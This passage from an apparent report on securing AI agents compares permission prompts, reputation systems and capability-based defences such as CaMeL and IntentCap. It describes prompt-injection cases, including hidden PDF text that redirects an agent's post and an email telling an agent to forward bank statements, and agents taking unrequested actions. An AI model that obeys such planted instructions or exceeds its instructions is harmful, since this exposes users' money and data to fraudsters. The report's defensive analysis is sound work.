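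Another group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower, although Yan had expected that such rules might give people stronger control. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it saw.

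Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller can change her mind about insurance. None of the actions came from an attacker, and no real money was at stake. The experiment shows that people readily let an agent exceed its instructions when the extra step looks helpful, which is how a competent fraudster would disguise an attack.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules covered whole programming languages, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

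*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. People write reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often unattended agents cause harm.

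Anthropic has concluded that some users shouldn't have to answer permission prompts. Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can read a command, but Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work. For Cowork, Anthropic argues that administrators should set fixed limits wherever judging an exception would require expertise that the typical user lacks. For example, an accounts clerk can judge a prompt that shows a supplier's bank details but lacks the expertise to judge one that shows a line of code.

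### Why careful reading rarely pays

Suppose that the invoice agent shows the clerk 100 prompts a day and that one in 10,000 is malicious. Both numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real share. On average she will see one malicious prompt every 100 working days, or between two and three a year. The chance that a month of 20 working days contains none at all is

0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

In most months, then, the clerk could read every prompt carefully and still click "Allow" each time, just as she would have without reading. If reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, she spends 33 minutes a day reading prompts, or nearly 56 hours for each malicious one.

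Let *q* be the share of prompts that are malicious, *g* the increase in the chance of catching one through careful reading, *L* the loss it would prevent and *c* the cost of reading one prompt. Careful reading pays if

*q* × *g* × *L* > *c*.

If the clerk's time costs €36 an hour, 20 seconds of careful reading costs €0.20. Suppose this reading raises her chance of catching an attack from 14%, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, to 80%. It is then worth its cost only if an attack would cost more than about €3,000, so it is barely worthwhile for the €4,200 invoice. If the attack is well disguised and careful reading raises her chance to only 40%, the threshold rises to about €7,700, and the company would be better off if she clicked through.

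Her own incentives are weaker still, because she spends the 33 minutes while the company bears the loss. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust.

A group is more likely to notice an attack than any one user. If a campaign sends the same malicious request to 20 clerks and each independently has a 13.6% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Most of the 20 would still approve the request, but the company could learn of the attack quickly if the clerk who noticed had somewhere to report it and someone acted on the report.

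### Fewer and better prompts

Defenders of user control can reply that this evidence reflects bad prompts more than bad judgment by users. On this view, a product should settle routine matters without asking, and ask only about the few decisions where the user has information the software lacks.

Vendors can show users fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that the sandbox in Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. The same cut would leave the clerk with 16 prompts a day, which she could read carefully in five minutes. If the sandbox never let a malicious action through without a prompt, one prompt in 1,600 would be malicious, and careful reading would be worth its cost if an attack cost more than about €485, rather than €3,000. But she would still see an attack only once every 100 working days on average, so she would get no more practice at spotting one.

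People seem to engage more when the question is worth answering. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They are evidently reading the plans, though they may reject them because they want the work done differently rather than because they have noticed a danger.

Better options can also lead people to grant less access. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that offered people limited permissions and reused each approval only within its limits. Before the test, only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. With the new system, they chose a limited permission 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the standard prompts. The study was small, and it measured what people granted, not whether they caught attacks.

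For the changed bank details, a specific prompt might show the clerk that the new account differs from the one the company has paid since March, along with the supplier's phone number from the company's own records. She could settle the matter with a two-minute call. Such a prompt fits Li and colleagues' finding that effective warnings interrupt people's work and take little effort to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that a prompt could show whether the user can undo the action, and that vendors could reserve stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

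Most current prompts are far from this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that the most informative displays accompany plans and file edits, while the most common prompts show a raw command on a single line. Some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context, so users have to guess what they are approving.

Translating a technical request into plain language also introduces errors. Yan had a model sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, based on the developers' descriptions. In a simulation, a user's ban on a category would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it. Yan did not test descriptions written to mislead.

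Yan's experiment also gives a reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough. In a third group, a model handled eight routine actions and showed participants only the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to cause fatigue, so fewer prompts might still help someone who sees 100 a day.

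A field experiment could settle the question. Researchers would randomly assign people who use agents in their own jobs to see either many brief prompts or a few specific ones, and would occasionally plant harmless imitation attacks over several months. They would measure how many imitation attacks people stopped, how many legitimate requests people refused and how much time people spent. Attacks that the filter let through without asking anyone would have to count as failures, since otherwise a product could improve its score by not showing users the hard cases. User judgment would deserve a place among an agent's main defences if people with the better prompts still caught most of the attacks in the third month, but not if their success rate fell to near the testers' 5%.

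Existing studies show that it is feasible to compare prompt designs and to track users' decisions for weeks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs and collected 960 decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests. Two of the designs presented the same facts but organized them differently, which separates the effect of clearer presentation from that of more information. But each person made only 12 decisions, too few to cause fatigue. Cao (2020) followed 1,780 Android users in ten countries for 30 days and recorded how they answered permission requests on their own phones. Vendors could help by publishing how many of the prompts they show turn out to be malicious, since the value of a user's attention depends on that number.

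## The case for reputation systems and webs of trust

Someone who notices an attack protects other people only if the judgment reaches them. Reputation systems and webs of trust pass these judgments on, so an agent can use other people's experience to decide whether to trust a source that neither it nor its user has dealt with.

Suppose the manufacturer receives its first invoice from a small label printer. Some of the manufacturer's trading partners have dealt with the printer before. The simplest way to use their experience is to add up their ratings, as the auction site eBay did in the early 2000s. A plain sum counts every opinion equally, so the printer could raise its score by inventing customers who rate it highly.

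Another simple rule is to accept anyone at the end of a chain of recommendations. If the manufacturer trusts its accountant, the accountant trusts a bakery, and the bakery trusts the printer, then the manufacturer accepts the printer. Levien (2004) points out in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, a draft doctoral thesis, that under this rule a single mistaken recommendation lets an attacker bring in any number of false members. Better schemes limit whose opinions count and how much they count.

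### The PGP rule

PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, is an encryption program from 1991. Each user keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. If the label printer signs its emails with its private key, anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key sent them and that nobody has altered them. But a fraudster can make a key and put the printer's name on it. PGP deals with this through a web of trust, in which participants vouch for one another by signing each other's public keys, and each participant decides whose vouching counts.

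The user has to distinguish validity from trust. Linux Foundation's *pgp web of trust delegated trust and keyservers* uses "validity" for the certainty that a key belongs to the person it names, and "trust" for the user's confidence in that person as a judge of other people's keys. The software calculates validity, but the user sets trust by hand. A clerk may be certain that a key belongs to a packaging supplier but not trust the supplier to vouch for other keys, because it signs any key it receives.

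By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if it meets both of these conditions:

- The user has signed it, or one fully trusted person has, or three marginally trusted people have.
- The chain of signatures leading back to the user is no more than five steps long.

Only signatures from keys that are already valid count, according to GnuPG's *marginals-needed*.

Suppose the clerk has signed her accountant's key and trusts the accountant fully. The accountant has signed the keys of a bakery, a toy maker and a furniture maker, so those three keys are valid. All three firms have signed the label printer's key, but it isn't valid yet because the clerk hasn't said whether she trusts their judgment. She marks the bakery and the toy maker as marginally trusted, which leaves her one short of the three she needs. When she marks the furniture maker too, the printer's key becomes valid. The chain from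 clerk to accountant to firm to printer has three steps, so it would fail if she lowered the limit on chain length to two. GnuPG's automated tests, included in the source code of the DragonFly BSD operating system, check the same sequence.

The limit on chain length matters because errors accumulate. If each link is sound 95% of the time, a chain of five is sound only 77% of the time. Sequoia, a newer program for the same kind of keys, had no such limit when a developer wrote *Support gpg's `--marginals-needed` option*. The developer thought a limit was unnecessary because the software could search long chains quickly, but searching faster doesn't make the links more reliable.

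The clerk can tell from a valid key that the printer sent the invoice, but not that the invoice is correct or that the printer's website is safe for her agent to read. For an email about changed bank details, though, knowing who sent it is most of what she needs, since a fraudster who hasn't stolen the supplier's private key can't sign as the supplier. Users do have to decide whom to trust. According to GnuPG's wiki, most people don't want to do this work, and without it the program verifies only the keys a user has signed directly.

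### EigenTrust

A reputation system can spare users the work of judging each participant themselves by calculating one score for each. Each rating counts in proportion to the rater's own score. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents such a system for file-sharing networks, where some members were handing out fake or damaged files.

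Each participant *i* first counts its good experiences with participant *j* and subtracts the bad ones, which gives *s*ᵢⱼ. EigenTrust replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total, so that everyone has the same amount of trust to hand out:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0).

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*, and the sum runs over every participant *k* that *i* has rated. A participant who has no positive ratings to give passes its trust to the pre-trusted participants, a few members whom the designers trust from the start. The system then updates everyone's score, over and over, until the scores stop changing:

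new *t*ᵢ = (1 − *a*) × (*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + *c*₂ᵢ*t*₂ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *a* × *p*ᵢ.

In this formula, *t*ᵢ is the score of participant *i*, *n* is the number of participants, and the scores add up to 1. The number *p*ᵢ is *i*'s share of the starting trust, which is zero for anyone who isn't pre-trusted. The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust returns to the pre-trusted participants in each round.

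In a hypothetical example, the agents of three honest companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, exchange supplier records and rate what they receive. Each company divides its trust equally between the other two. Alder is the only pre-trusted company, and *a* is 0.2. Alder ends up with 42.9% of the trust, and Birch and Cedar with 28.6% each. Alder's score follows from the formula: 0.8 × (half of 28.6% + half of 28.6%) + 20% = 42.9%.

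Two dishonest companies, Thorn and Thistle, now join and rate only each other. They receive no trust as long as no honest company rates them. Then Thorn supplies Cedar with a few correct records, and Cedar moves a fifth of its trust to Thorn, leaving 40% each for Alder and Birch. The table shows how the scores then depend on who is pre-trusted.

| Situation | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Thorn and Thistle together |
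|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colluders; Alder pre-trusted | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% | – |
| Colluders; Alder pre-trusted | 36.2% | 21.9% | 23.3% | 18.6% |
| Colluders; Alder and Thorn pre-trusted equally | 18.1% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 59.3% |
| Colluders; only Thorn pre-trusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Colluders; nobody pre-trusted (*a* = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The ratings are identical in the last four rows. When nobody is pre-trusted, a little trust passes from Cedar to Thorn in every round and never returns, so the colluders end up with all of it. When Alder is pre-trusted, a fifth of all trust returns to Alder each round, which takes trust away from the colluders. If Thorn is pre-trusted, the same mechanism sends trust to the colluders.

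Whoever picks the pre-trusted participants therefore largely decides the result, even if thousands of members do the rating. Kamvar and colleagues suggest pre-trusting the network's designers or its first members and stress that none of them may belong to a malicious group, but leave open how best to choose them. A larger *a* gives more protection. At 0.5, Thorn and Thistle would get only 3.8%, but the scores would reflect Alder's position more and other members' experience less, which defeats the purpose of asking them.

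Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks in which 40% of members colluded and always sent bad files. EigenTrust cut the share of bad downloads from about 87% to about 10%, and many of the remaining bad files came from honest members who sent them by mistake. The calculation needed no central server because several other members worked out each member's score and settled disagreements by majority vote.

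When the colluders sent good files half the time, bad downloads rose to 28%. They could supply fewer good files by splitting the work, with some members behaving perfectly and using the reputation they earned to vouch for others who sent only bad files. Spreading 5,000 bad files this way took about 400 good ones, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed good and bad. Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust does not stop a member who sends a virus once in every hundred requests. That is a serious gap for an agent that makes payments, since a fraudster could supply 99 correct bank accounts to get one false one accepted.

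### False identities

Thorn could have invented the company Thistle, and could invent a thousand more. In the mailing list exchange *How to find and verify a trust path?* (2013), Jägenstedt suggested giving marginal trust to every PGP key in the world and requiring several signatures, so that an attacker would have to deceive several people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor replied that one person can hold many keys.

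In a Sybil attack, someone creates false identities to gain influence in a system that counts participants. The name comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which examined whether a network without a central authority could prevent such attacks. One defence is to make each newcomer prove it has its own computer, for example by solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse one computer for as many identities as it likes.

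A network that lets members vouch for newcomers is still vulnerable to false identities. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. An attacker can also exploit members who test newcomers at different times. In a network with 300 honest members, a single attacker with an ordinary computer can divide them into 100 groups of three, show a different identity to each group in turn, and collect three vouchers for each of the 100 identities.

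Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority that checks identities, except under conditions no large network could meet. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes one drawback of such an authority: it must ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, which in practice means checks by hand or in person. Many apparently decentralized systems already depend implicitly on a central authority. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organizations that allocate them.

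Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved a related limit on the scoring itself. They call a reputation function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that, as Traupman puts it, relabelling the participants leaves the scores unchanged. No symmetric function can be Sybil-proof, because an attacker can create a false twin of every member and copy the members' ratings of one another onto the twins. The twin of the most respected member then occupies the same position as the original, and a symmetric function must give both the same score.

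To resist false identities, a scoring method must treat some participants differently from the start. It can begin with members the designers chose, as EigenTrust does, or with whoever is asking, as PGP does. If EigenTrust instead gave every identity an equal share of the starting trust, 97 false identities that rated only each other would hold 97% of the trust in a network with three honest companies.

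A fixed starting point limits the gain from cheating but does not eliminate it. In the example with Alder pre-trusted, Thorn would score 4.4% on its own, but inventing Thistle as a partner raises its score to 10.3%. Thorn and its invented partners can together hold at most 18.6%, however many there are, because all their trust has to come through Cedar.

### How Advogato limits the damage

Levien rejects the view that Sybil attacks make a central identity service necessary. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (1998), he and Alexander Aiken had proposed a defence based on network flow, the mathematics of how much can pass through a set of pipes. Levien built a later version into Advogato, a website for free-software developers that he launched in November 1999. Its members certified one another as competent developers, and only members who passed the network-flow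 calculation could post articles.

Trust in Advogato starts from a "seed", one or more accounts fixed in the software, and flows outward along the certificates. Each member has a capacity that shrinks with distance from the seed. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) reports that the seed had a capacity of 800, members one or two steps away 200, and those three steps away 50. Every accepted member uses up one unit and can pass on the rest. The software looks for the set of routes that gets the most members accepted.

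Suppose an attacker persuades a member with a capacity of 50 to certify a false account. The attacker may have created a million accounts behind it, but only 49 units can reach them, so the site accepts at most 49. In general,

false accounts accepted ≤ Σ (*c*ₓ − 1),

where *c*ₓ is the capacity of member *x* and the sum covers every honest member who has certified a false account. If the attacker fools three members with capacities of 50 and one with a capacity of 200, the limit is 3 × 49 + 199 = 346. This is a different goal from Douceur's. Advogato doesn't try to establish that two accounts belong to two people, only to cap the number of impostors that each mistake lets in.

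Honest newcomers also need the capacity that the cap limits, so an extra certificate can change the routes and exclude someone the site had accepted. Levien considers this unavoidable in a method that resists attack well.

Ruderman found a more serious flaw. The limit depends on capacities after the attack, and an attacker can raise them. In his example, the attacker fools 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 each and one well-placed member with a capacity of 400. At these capacities, the formula seems to allow 399 false accounts. But the false account certified by the well-placed member can certify the 400 distant members, bringing them close enough to the seed to have a capacity of 25 each. The limit then rises to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999. Ruderman found that PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links, avoids this problem if its starting points are well chosen. It limits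 an attacker's gain according to how important the fooled pages were before the attack.

### Proposals for agents

Several recent proposals apply these ideas to AI agents. The best known is ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain. It sets up three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another stores feedback from its users, and the third records the results of independent checks on its work. A company's agent could look up an unfamiliar agent there before sending it data or money.

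ERC-8004 standardizes how people record feedback but not how to turn it into a decision. Blockchain addresses cost almost nothing to create, so an agent's owner can use hundreds of them to post glowing reviews of the agent. The standard's text acknowledges this and leaves it to others to rate the reviewers. Anyone who requests a summary of an agent's feedback can choose which reviewers to include, and that choice serves the same purpose as EigenTrust's pre-trusted participants. The registries have been running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, but protection against false reviews still depends on what each user adds.

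Some blockchain projects discourage false identities by requiring a deposit that misbehaving participants lose. Chitra, Penna and Schneider, in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, studied this in networks where participants use deposits to back several services at once. They found that no rule for taking deposits can deter both attackers who use many identities together and attackers who keep some identities out of the attack to protect their deposits. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, accept that false identities will exist in economies based on digital tokens and try to limit what those identities gain.

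Signed endorsements are another approach. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers work together, an agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and its maker can sign the card. The signature shows who issued the card, but not that anyone else recommends the agent. An endorsement would come from a third party, such as a bank that has tested version 2.3 of an accounting connector and found that it only reads invoices. The World Wide Web Consortium's Verifiable Credentials standard, whose second version dates from 2025, offers a format for such signed statements.

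A company could then apply the PGP rule to connectors. Its agent would accept a version if either the company's auditor or three of its trading partners had endorsed it. The formats for this exist, but companies would still have to agree on what an endorser must test and how to withdraw an endorsement. None of the enterprise controls described earlier combines outside endorsements in this way.

### Why many judges might be safer

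Like separate decisions by users, reputation systems and webs of trust leave an attacker no single authority to corrupt. They can also make mistakes less likely by combining judgments. Suppose a company asks ten trading partners about new suppliers and requires three endorsements. If each partner independently has a 5% chance of endorsing a particular fraudster, the chance that at least three do is about 1.2%, compared with 5% for a single reviewer with the same error rate. The advantage disappears if the company also accepts one particular partner's endorsement on its own, because that partner's mistake is then enough to admit the fraudster. It shrinks if the partners leave the decision to agents running on the same model, which will tend to make the same mistakes.

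A personal web of trust also limits how far a mistake spreads. Companies choose different people to trust, so an accountant who is fooled misleads only their own clients. A global score lacks this advantage because everyone sees the same number. Kamvar and colleagues offer a compromise in which each participant blends the global score with its own experience, so it can avoid a source that has treated it badly even if others are satisfied.

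Reputation systems can also draw on many judges to cover sources that no central reviewer would reach. A label-printing company with 30 customers is too small to justify four hours of a specialist's time, but those customers already know whether it delivers and where they send their payments, and they can easily share that knowledge. The method works less well for a new supplier with no customers, and strict rules can prevent it from getting any. In EigenTrust's simulations, Kamvar and colleagues reserved 10% of download choices for members with no reputation, so that newcomers could earn one. They admit that an attacker could flood that pool with false identities, and suggest making each new identity harder to create, for example by having applicants read distorted text, which software can now do easily.

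Finally, the people closest to a source are often the first to learn that something has changed. At the earlier rate of €4,200 a day, 20 companies that each take 11 days to discover and replace a fraudster's bank details lose €924,000 in total. If a clerk at one company phones the supplier on the first day and all 20 companies act on her warning by the end of the second, they lose €168,000.

That benefit depends on a way to spread warnings about bad sources, which the classic schemes largely lack. PGP users vouch for keys they believe are genuine, and EigenTrust counts a negative balance of ratings as zero, so a source that has cheated someone gets the same score from that person as a stranger would. A scheme for agents would need separate warnings and some protection against competitors who send false ones.

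Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many reputation systems work only because their operators keep the algorithms secret or avoid high-stakes uses. He designed one with a proven limit on the harm that dishonest users can do, however many users there are. Honest users' worst-case losses grow more slowly than the number of interactions, so the worst-case average per interaction falls as they interact more. This guarantee suits a company that makes thousands of small purchases, but it is less reassuring for one whose agent might send its whole mailbox to the wrong party in a single interaction.

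## The case for capability-based access, and what it leaves undecided

A company can guard against a single ruinous message by limiting its agent's permissions for each task, whatever the agent reads. These permissions are called capabilities, an idea from operating systems that predates AI agents by decades.

### The confused deputy

The classic example is an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy recalls in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) that customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging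 notes. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, so the notes replaced the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it worked with two sets of permissions, Tymshare's and the customer's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command to switch between them, but some programs needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

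An access list records who may use a resource. Tymshare's operating system applied such a rule correctly, but the billing records were still lost because the rule covered the compiler and not the customer who had chosen the file. A capability both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. Under Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the file that should receive the notes. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over, and knowing the file's name would not help. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

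The invoice agent is also a deputy, because it has the company's permission to make payments and takes account numbers from suppliers' emails. If the only check is whether the agent may pay, a fraudster can divert a payment by emailing a different account number. If the agent instead holds the capability described earlier, which allows payment only into the account on file, the account number in the email has no effect.

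Language models complicate this solution. At Tymshare, a programmer had decided in advance which file the compiler would use for each purpose. An agent chooses among its capabilities as it reads, so an email might lead it to misuse one it legitimately holds, for example by sending one supplier another supplier's prices. The system therefore also has to control what can influence those choices.

### How CaMeL separates reading from acting

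Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent's work between a privileged language model, which plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined one, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed this idea into a working system called CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL handles a task.

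Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay today's invoice from the packaging supplier and send the purchasing manager a summary. The privileged model sees only her request and a description of the available tools. From these it writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
email   = find_email(sender="packaging supplier", date="today")
amount  = quarantined_model("What total is due?", email)
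summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this invoice.", email)
pay(account=account_on_file("packaging supplier"), amount=amount)
send_email(to="purchasing manager", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns the amount and the summary. The interpreter stores both, and the privileged model never sees them. If the email contains an instruction to forward last quarter's bank statements, that instruction may alter the quarantined model's output and may even appear in the summary. But the quarantined model can't send anything, and no line of the program sends bank statements.

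The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The tags stay attached when the program combines or edits values. Here, the amount and the summary are tagged as coming from the supplier's email, and the account number as coming from the company's records.

Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as Python functions that inspect a proposed action and its details and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The manufacturer might permit a payment only if the account number comes from its own records, and an email only if every recipient may read everything in it. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can block an action that fails the check or prompt the user to confirm it.

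The main guarantee, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that the user's request and other trusted information fix the possible sequences of actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. An email can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add an action. The tags and policies deal with the remaining danger that the email supplies a harmful value for an action the program already contains.

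Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present, plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Its planning model sees trusted results directly. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a label such as "email body 1". If the agent combines two values *x* and *y*, their tags combine as follows:

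readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If each group could also edit its document, any of the four might have influenced the summary.

### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. The benchmark plants attacks in the data the agent reads, then records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

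Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, cite a task completion rate of 77% for CaMeL, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests found a much larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, compared several defences on five models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used only the banking tasks, but ran CaMeL both with and without its policy checks.

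| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure that Singh and Srinivasa cite | 84% | 77% | – |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | – | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| Fan and colleagues, all tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 31% | None |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off, two models | – | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on, same models | – | 37.5% for both | 0 of 588 |

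The tests used different models and adapted the code differently, which probably explains part of the gap between 77% and 30%. The comparison by Garby and colleagues is the most informative because it changes only the policies. Separating the two models already stopped nearly every attack, and turning on the policies stopped the rest but roughly halved the work the agent completed. With only 16 different banking tasks, though, the margin of error is wide. A careful company might also want to block some of those tasks, such as reading a file and making whatever payment it specifies.

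FIDES shows a similar trade-off. An ordinary agent built on GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments without policies and 42% with them. FIDES averaged 50% with policies. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. AgentDojo counted three attacks as successful against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none had really succeeded.

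Better models lose less performance when they must plan without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, with no policies, on 112 professional tasks that a lead agent divides among specialist agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These figures don't include tasks that would fail because of policies. Those failures may not decrease in the same way as models improve, since a better planner still can't take an action that a policy forbids.

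AgentDojo's attacks are also now too weak to test the newest models well. In a version of the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Attacks on the older GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. For current models, the argument for CaMeL therefore depends less on benchmark scores than on its guarantee, which doesn't depend on how good the attacker is.

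### Permission for each detail of an action

A policy that treats an action as a single unit will block too much or too little. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page should determine the text of the email but not the recipient. Their system, PACT, gives each detail of an action a role, such as "target" for a recipient or "content" for a message, and applies a stricter rule to targets. On the three models where PACT stopped every attack, it completed 38% to 46% of tasks, compared with 29% to 31% for CaMeL. Fan and colleagues present CaMeL and FIDES as judging whole actions, but both can apply different rules to a recipient and a message, so the improvement may come partly from better rules.

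*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, September 2026) presents IntentCap, a design based entirely on the source of each detail. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and post one issue (a work ticket) in a named code repository. Hidden text in a PDF tells the agent to post the issue in the attacker's repository instead. An allow-list of websites wouldn't help, because both repositories can be on the same permitted site. The agent can also post to the wrong repository without an attacker, if it misreads a table heading as the repository's name.

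IntentCap divides everything the agent reads among four kinds of source and lets each one supply only certain details:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a skill, supply the procedure.
- A tool's definition supplies the form of the action and the credentials it needs.
- The working environment, including documents and tool results, supplies observed values.

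A PDF can therefore fill in a spreadsheet or the text of the issue, but it can't choose where the issue goes.

For each action, a language model proposes a lease, a short-lived permission that lists every detail of the action and where that detail came from. The lease for the issue contains the repository's name and points to the words in the user's request that it came from. It covers one issue and expires after use. An ordinary program then checks the lease. If the hidden text has led the model to propose the attacker's repository, the user's request contains no matching words, so the program rejects the lease. This works even if the model is completely fooled, because the model only proposes leases.

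Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks on legitimate actions. When they merged the four kinds of source into one trusted category, IntentCap wrongly accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have rejected. When they merged two kinds at a time, it wrongly accepted between 43% and 50%.

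The 94% figure shows how heavily the system depends on labelling sources correctly, not how often real attacks would succeed. If the system mistakes an attacker's text for the user's request, the attacker gains the user's authority. This could easily happen if the clerk pastes a supplier's email into her own message, so the prototype doesn't let pasted documents choose destinations or grant approvals. The prototype hasn't been tested against attackers who adapt to the labelling, or against end-to-end attacks, in which a live agent reads the malicious text and completes the task.

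*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a related system, checks each action immediately before it runs. In a small test of this kind, an automated attacker that adjusted its attempts failed to reach any of 30 forbidden goals. On full benchmarks, the system's completion rate for ordinary tasks was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. But the tested version can restore an action that one of its checks proposed blocking, so it lacks the full guarantee that Li, Wang and colleagues proved for a stricter version.

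### Why fewer trust decisions may be enough

The main advantage of capabilities is that they let an agent read an untrusted source without giving it any authority. Suppose the manufacturer wants a table of prices from 200 packaging firms it has never dealt with. Under an allow-list, someone has to review all 200 websites before the agent can start. Capabilities remove the need for that review, because text from a website can fill in the table but can't start a payment or open the mailbox. The company still has to decide what each kind of action requires, but there may be only a dozen kinds. One requirement must be that web addresses contain no private data, because fetching a page sends its address to the website.

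This protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing a deception, which models still do imperfectly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models followed planted instructions, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Capabilities also limit the damage if an attack succeeds, because an agent that can pay only €4,200 to one supplier can't empty the account.

Expiry can do some of the work of revocation. If a permission lasts for a time *T*, the earlier formula for steady losses becomes

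total loss ≈ *n* × *r* × min(*T*, *D* + *R*).

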